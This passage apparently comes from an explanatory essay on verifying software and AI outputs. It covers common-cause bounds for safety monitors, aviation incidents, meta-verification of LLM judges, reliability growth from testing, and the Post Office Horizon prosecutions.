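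That average combines the case where the monitor is perfect with the case where it is imperfect and may provide no protection at all. Every copy of an imperfect monitor has the same fault. If a company installs the monitor in 500 plants, most likely all 500 are good, but there is a small chance that none is, rather than a mix of 495 good ones and five bad ones.

The engineers don't know the two probabilities either. If they see the main system fail in a test, they may suspect that someone misunderstood the requirements, which would make them less confident in the monitor too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a probability *C* for faults that affect both channels, such as wrong requirements:

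P(both fail) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*A × *p*B.

This has the same form as the formula for a chain of verifiers, with *C* as the floor. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for the main system and 10⁻² for the monitor, for a total of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If the engineers could show that the main system's and monitor's probabilities were both 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be just above 10⁻⁵. British nuclear assessors also use 10⁻⁵ as the recommended limit for claims about common-cause failures.

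The value of *p*B is the weakest part of the argument. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for a simple, formally verified monitor, but acknowledge that nobody has experience in estimating them. The claim that the monitor is perfect is at least easy to refute, since a single dangerous failure in the final tests disproves it. The engineers then have to replace the monitor entirely.

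A monitor that never misses a danger can still raise false alarms. Where a false alarm could do serious harm, Littlewood and Rushby call for a much stronger claim, such as a probability of 10⁻⁶ that the monitor can raise one at all. They accept a weaker claim if a false alarm only makes a pilot run through a checklist.

The bound also depends on the monitor checking the right thing. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor that blanked the displays on American Airlines Flight 903 worked exactly as its designers had specified. In the Airbus A340 that ran short of fuel, a separate computer could warn of low fuel, but another computer ignored the warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead, which would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight.

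The team could protect its backups with a very small program that controls the deletion of old files. The program would refuse any request that would leave fewer than three backups with a passed restore test. The team could prove this property or test the program on every combination of a few files. But even a perfect program would rely on the restore test's results, so it would guarantee that three approved backups remain, but not that any of them is complete.

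The layered guards that Bloomfield and Rushby propose for AI systems also end at a guard that engineers can build and verify by conventional methods. Each added guard is useful only if it is easier to verify than the one before, since equally complex guards would only add levels.

### Models that check other models' verdicts

Many tasks have no formal specification, so no kernel or simple monitor can check them completely. For these tasks, developers often train a model as the verifier and have a second model check its verdicts, which they call *meta-verification*. In the version described in *CAPE* (Ball, 2025), the verifier grades an answer against written criteria and lists the problems it finds. The second model scores whether each problem really occurs in the answer, and the software removes any problem whose score is too low.

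Ball reports that the verifiers invented problems 19 percent of the time without this step and 4 percent with it. The developer, Superficial Labs, made these measurements itself.

Having a second model check the verifier's findings reduces only false alarms. The second model checks only the problems that the verifier listed, so it can't catch a fault that the verifier overlooked. Suppose an LLM judge reports that a restored database lacks its orders table. The second model can look for the table and reject the report if the table is there. But if the judge reports no problems, the second model would have to search the whole database to find one that the judge had missed. It would then be a second verifier, and it could miss the same faults as the judge if the two models share blind spots. The second model may also reject some real problems that the judge reported, which would raise the miss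 rate.

The scores from Ball's best verifiers had a correlation of 0.87 with expert judgments, where 1 would mean the two rose and fell exactly together. The correlation doesn't measure how many bad answers the verifiers accepted. A verifier that scored every answer one point too high could correlate perfectly with the experts and still pass work they would reject. Ball recommends adding human review for important judgments.

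DeepSeekMath-V2 achieved a more impressive result. The model writes mathematical proofs and improves them using a learned verifier, with meta-verification to catch flaws that the verifier wrongly reports. According to Ball, it solved five of the six problems in the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 in the Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These scores suggest that using the verifier to revise proofs helped.

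Ball's summary gives the scores but not who graded the proofs. If independent mathematicians did, the results are good evidence that the whole system works. If the developers relied on their own verifier or a similar model, the scores could be inflated by mistakes that all the models missed. Even independent grades would measure the finished proofs, not how often the verifier accepts a wrong one.

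AlphaProof, another system that Ball mentions, avoids part of this problem by writing its proofs in Lean, whose kernel checks them. Without such a kernel, adding a second model can make verdicts more accurate, but the second model also needs to be checked. Someone has to compare a sample of the verdicts with evidence that neither model produced.

### Consequences outside the chain

OpenSSH exposed the agent's wrong key formula because its developers had never seen the agent's specification. Users, auditors and physical events can similarly expose errors that a whole chain of verifiers has missed. The A340's empty tanks stopped two engines regardless of what its fuel computers had reported. A customer can notice that a payment has disappeared without knowing which databases the team put on its list.

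However, consequences can come too late. Regulators expect an airliner to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and testing alone can't establish this. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for *n* hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run another *n* hours without failure is only about one half. Testing one aircraft for a billion hours would take about 115,000 years.

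Other evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. If engineers are already 95 percent confident, from examining the design, that it contains no dangerous faults, *n* hours without failure make another 10*n* likely. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the first few aircraft might fly 100,000 hours in their first year. Ten thousand hours of tests would be enough to begin, and ten copies of the system running at once could complete them in about six weeks. The first year's flights then provide evidence for a larger fleet in the second year, and so on.

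This reasoning fails if conditions change, for example after a software update. Relying on it also exposes the first passengers to more risk than later ones, though Bloomfield and Rushby consider this acceptable if the initial risk is low enough. Koopman objects to the method when it relies only on tests and experience, but accepts it when engineers have good reasons for their initial confidence.

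Experience improves safety only if someone investigates the failures. Airlines have to report incidents, and investigators look for the cause even when nobody was hurt. After the A340 incident, they recommended that the separate fuel computer always be able to trigger its warning. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults considerably improves long-term safety, even if the fleet keeps flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect. But they warn against relying on recovery when a failure would cause irreversible harm.

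People also have to believe those who report the consequences. In Britain, the Post Office prosecuted many of the people who ran its branches because its Horizon accounting system showed money missing. These operators handled the actual cash and had complained that the system was wrong, but their complaints didn't correct it while the Post Office trusted the software more than it trusted them. Bloomfield and Rushby use the case to argue that some records need the same care as safety functions, because without them it can be very difficult to prove that a system failed.

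Nobody uses a backup until a disaster, so the team has to arrange for people to try it. Twice a year, it could restore everything to an isolated set of machines and ask employees from finance and customer service to work there for a day. They would bring their own recent cases, such as an order to change, a refund to check and an invoice to print. If the backup was missing invoices, the first person who tried to print one would find out.
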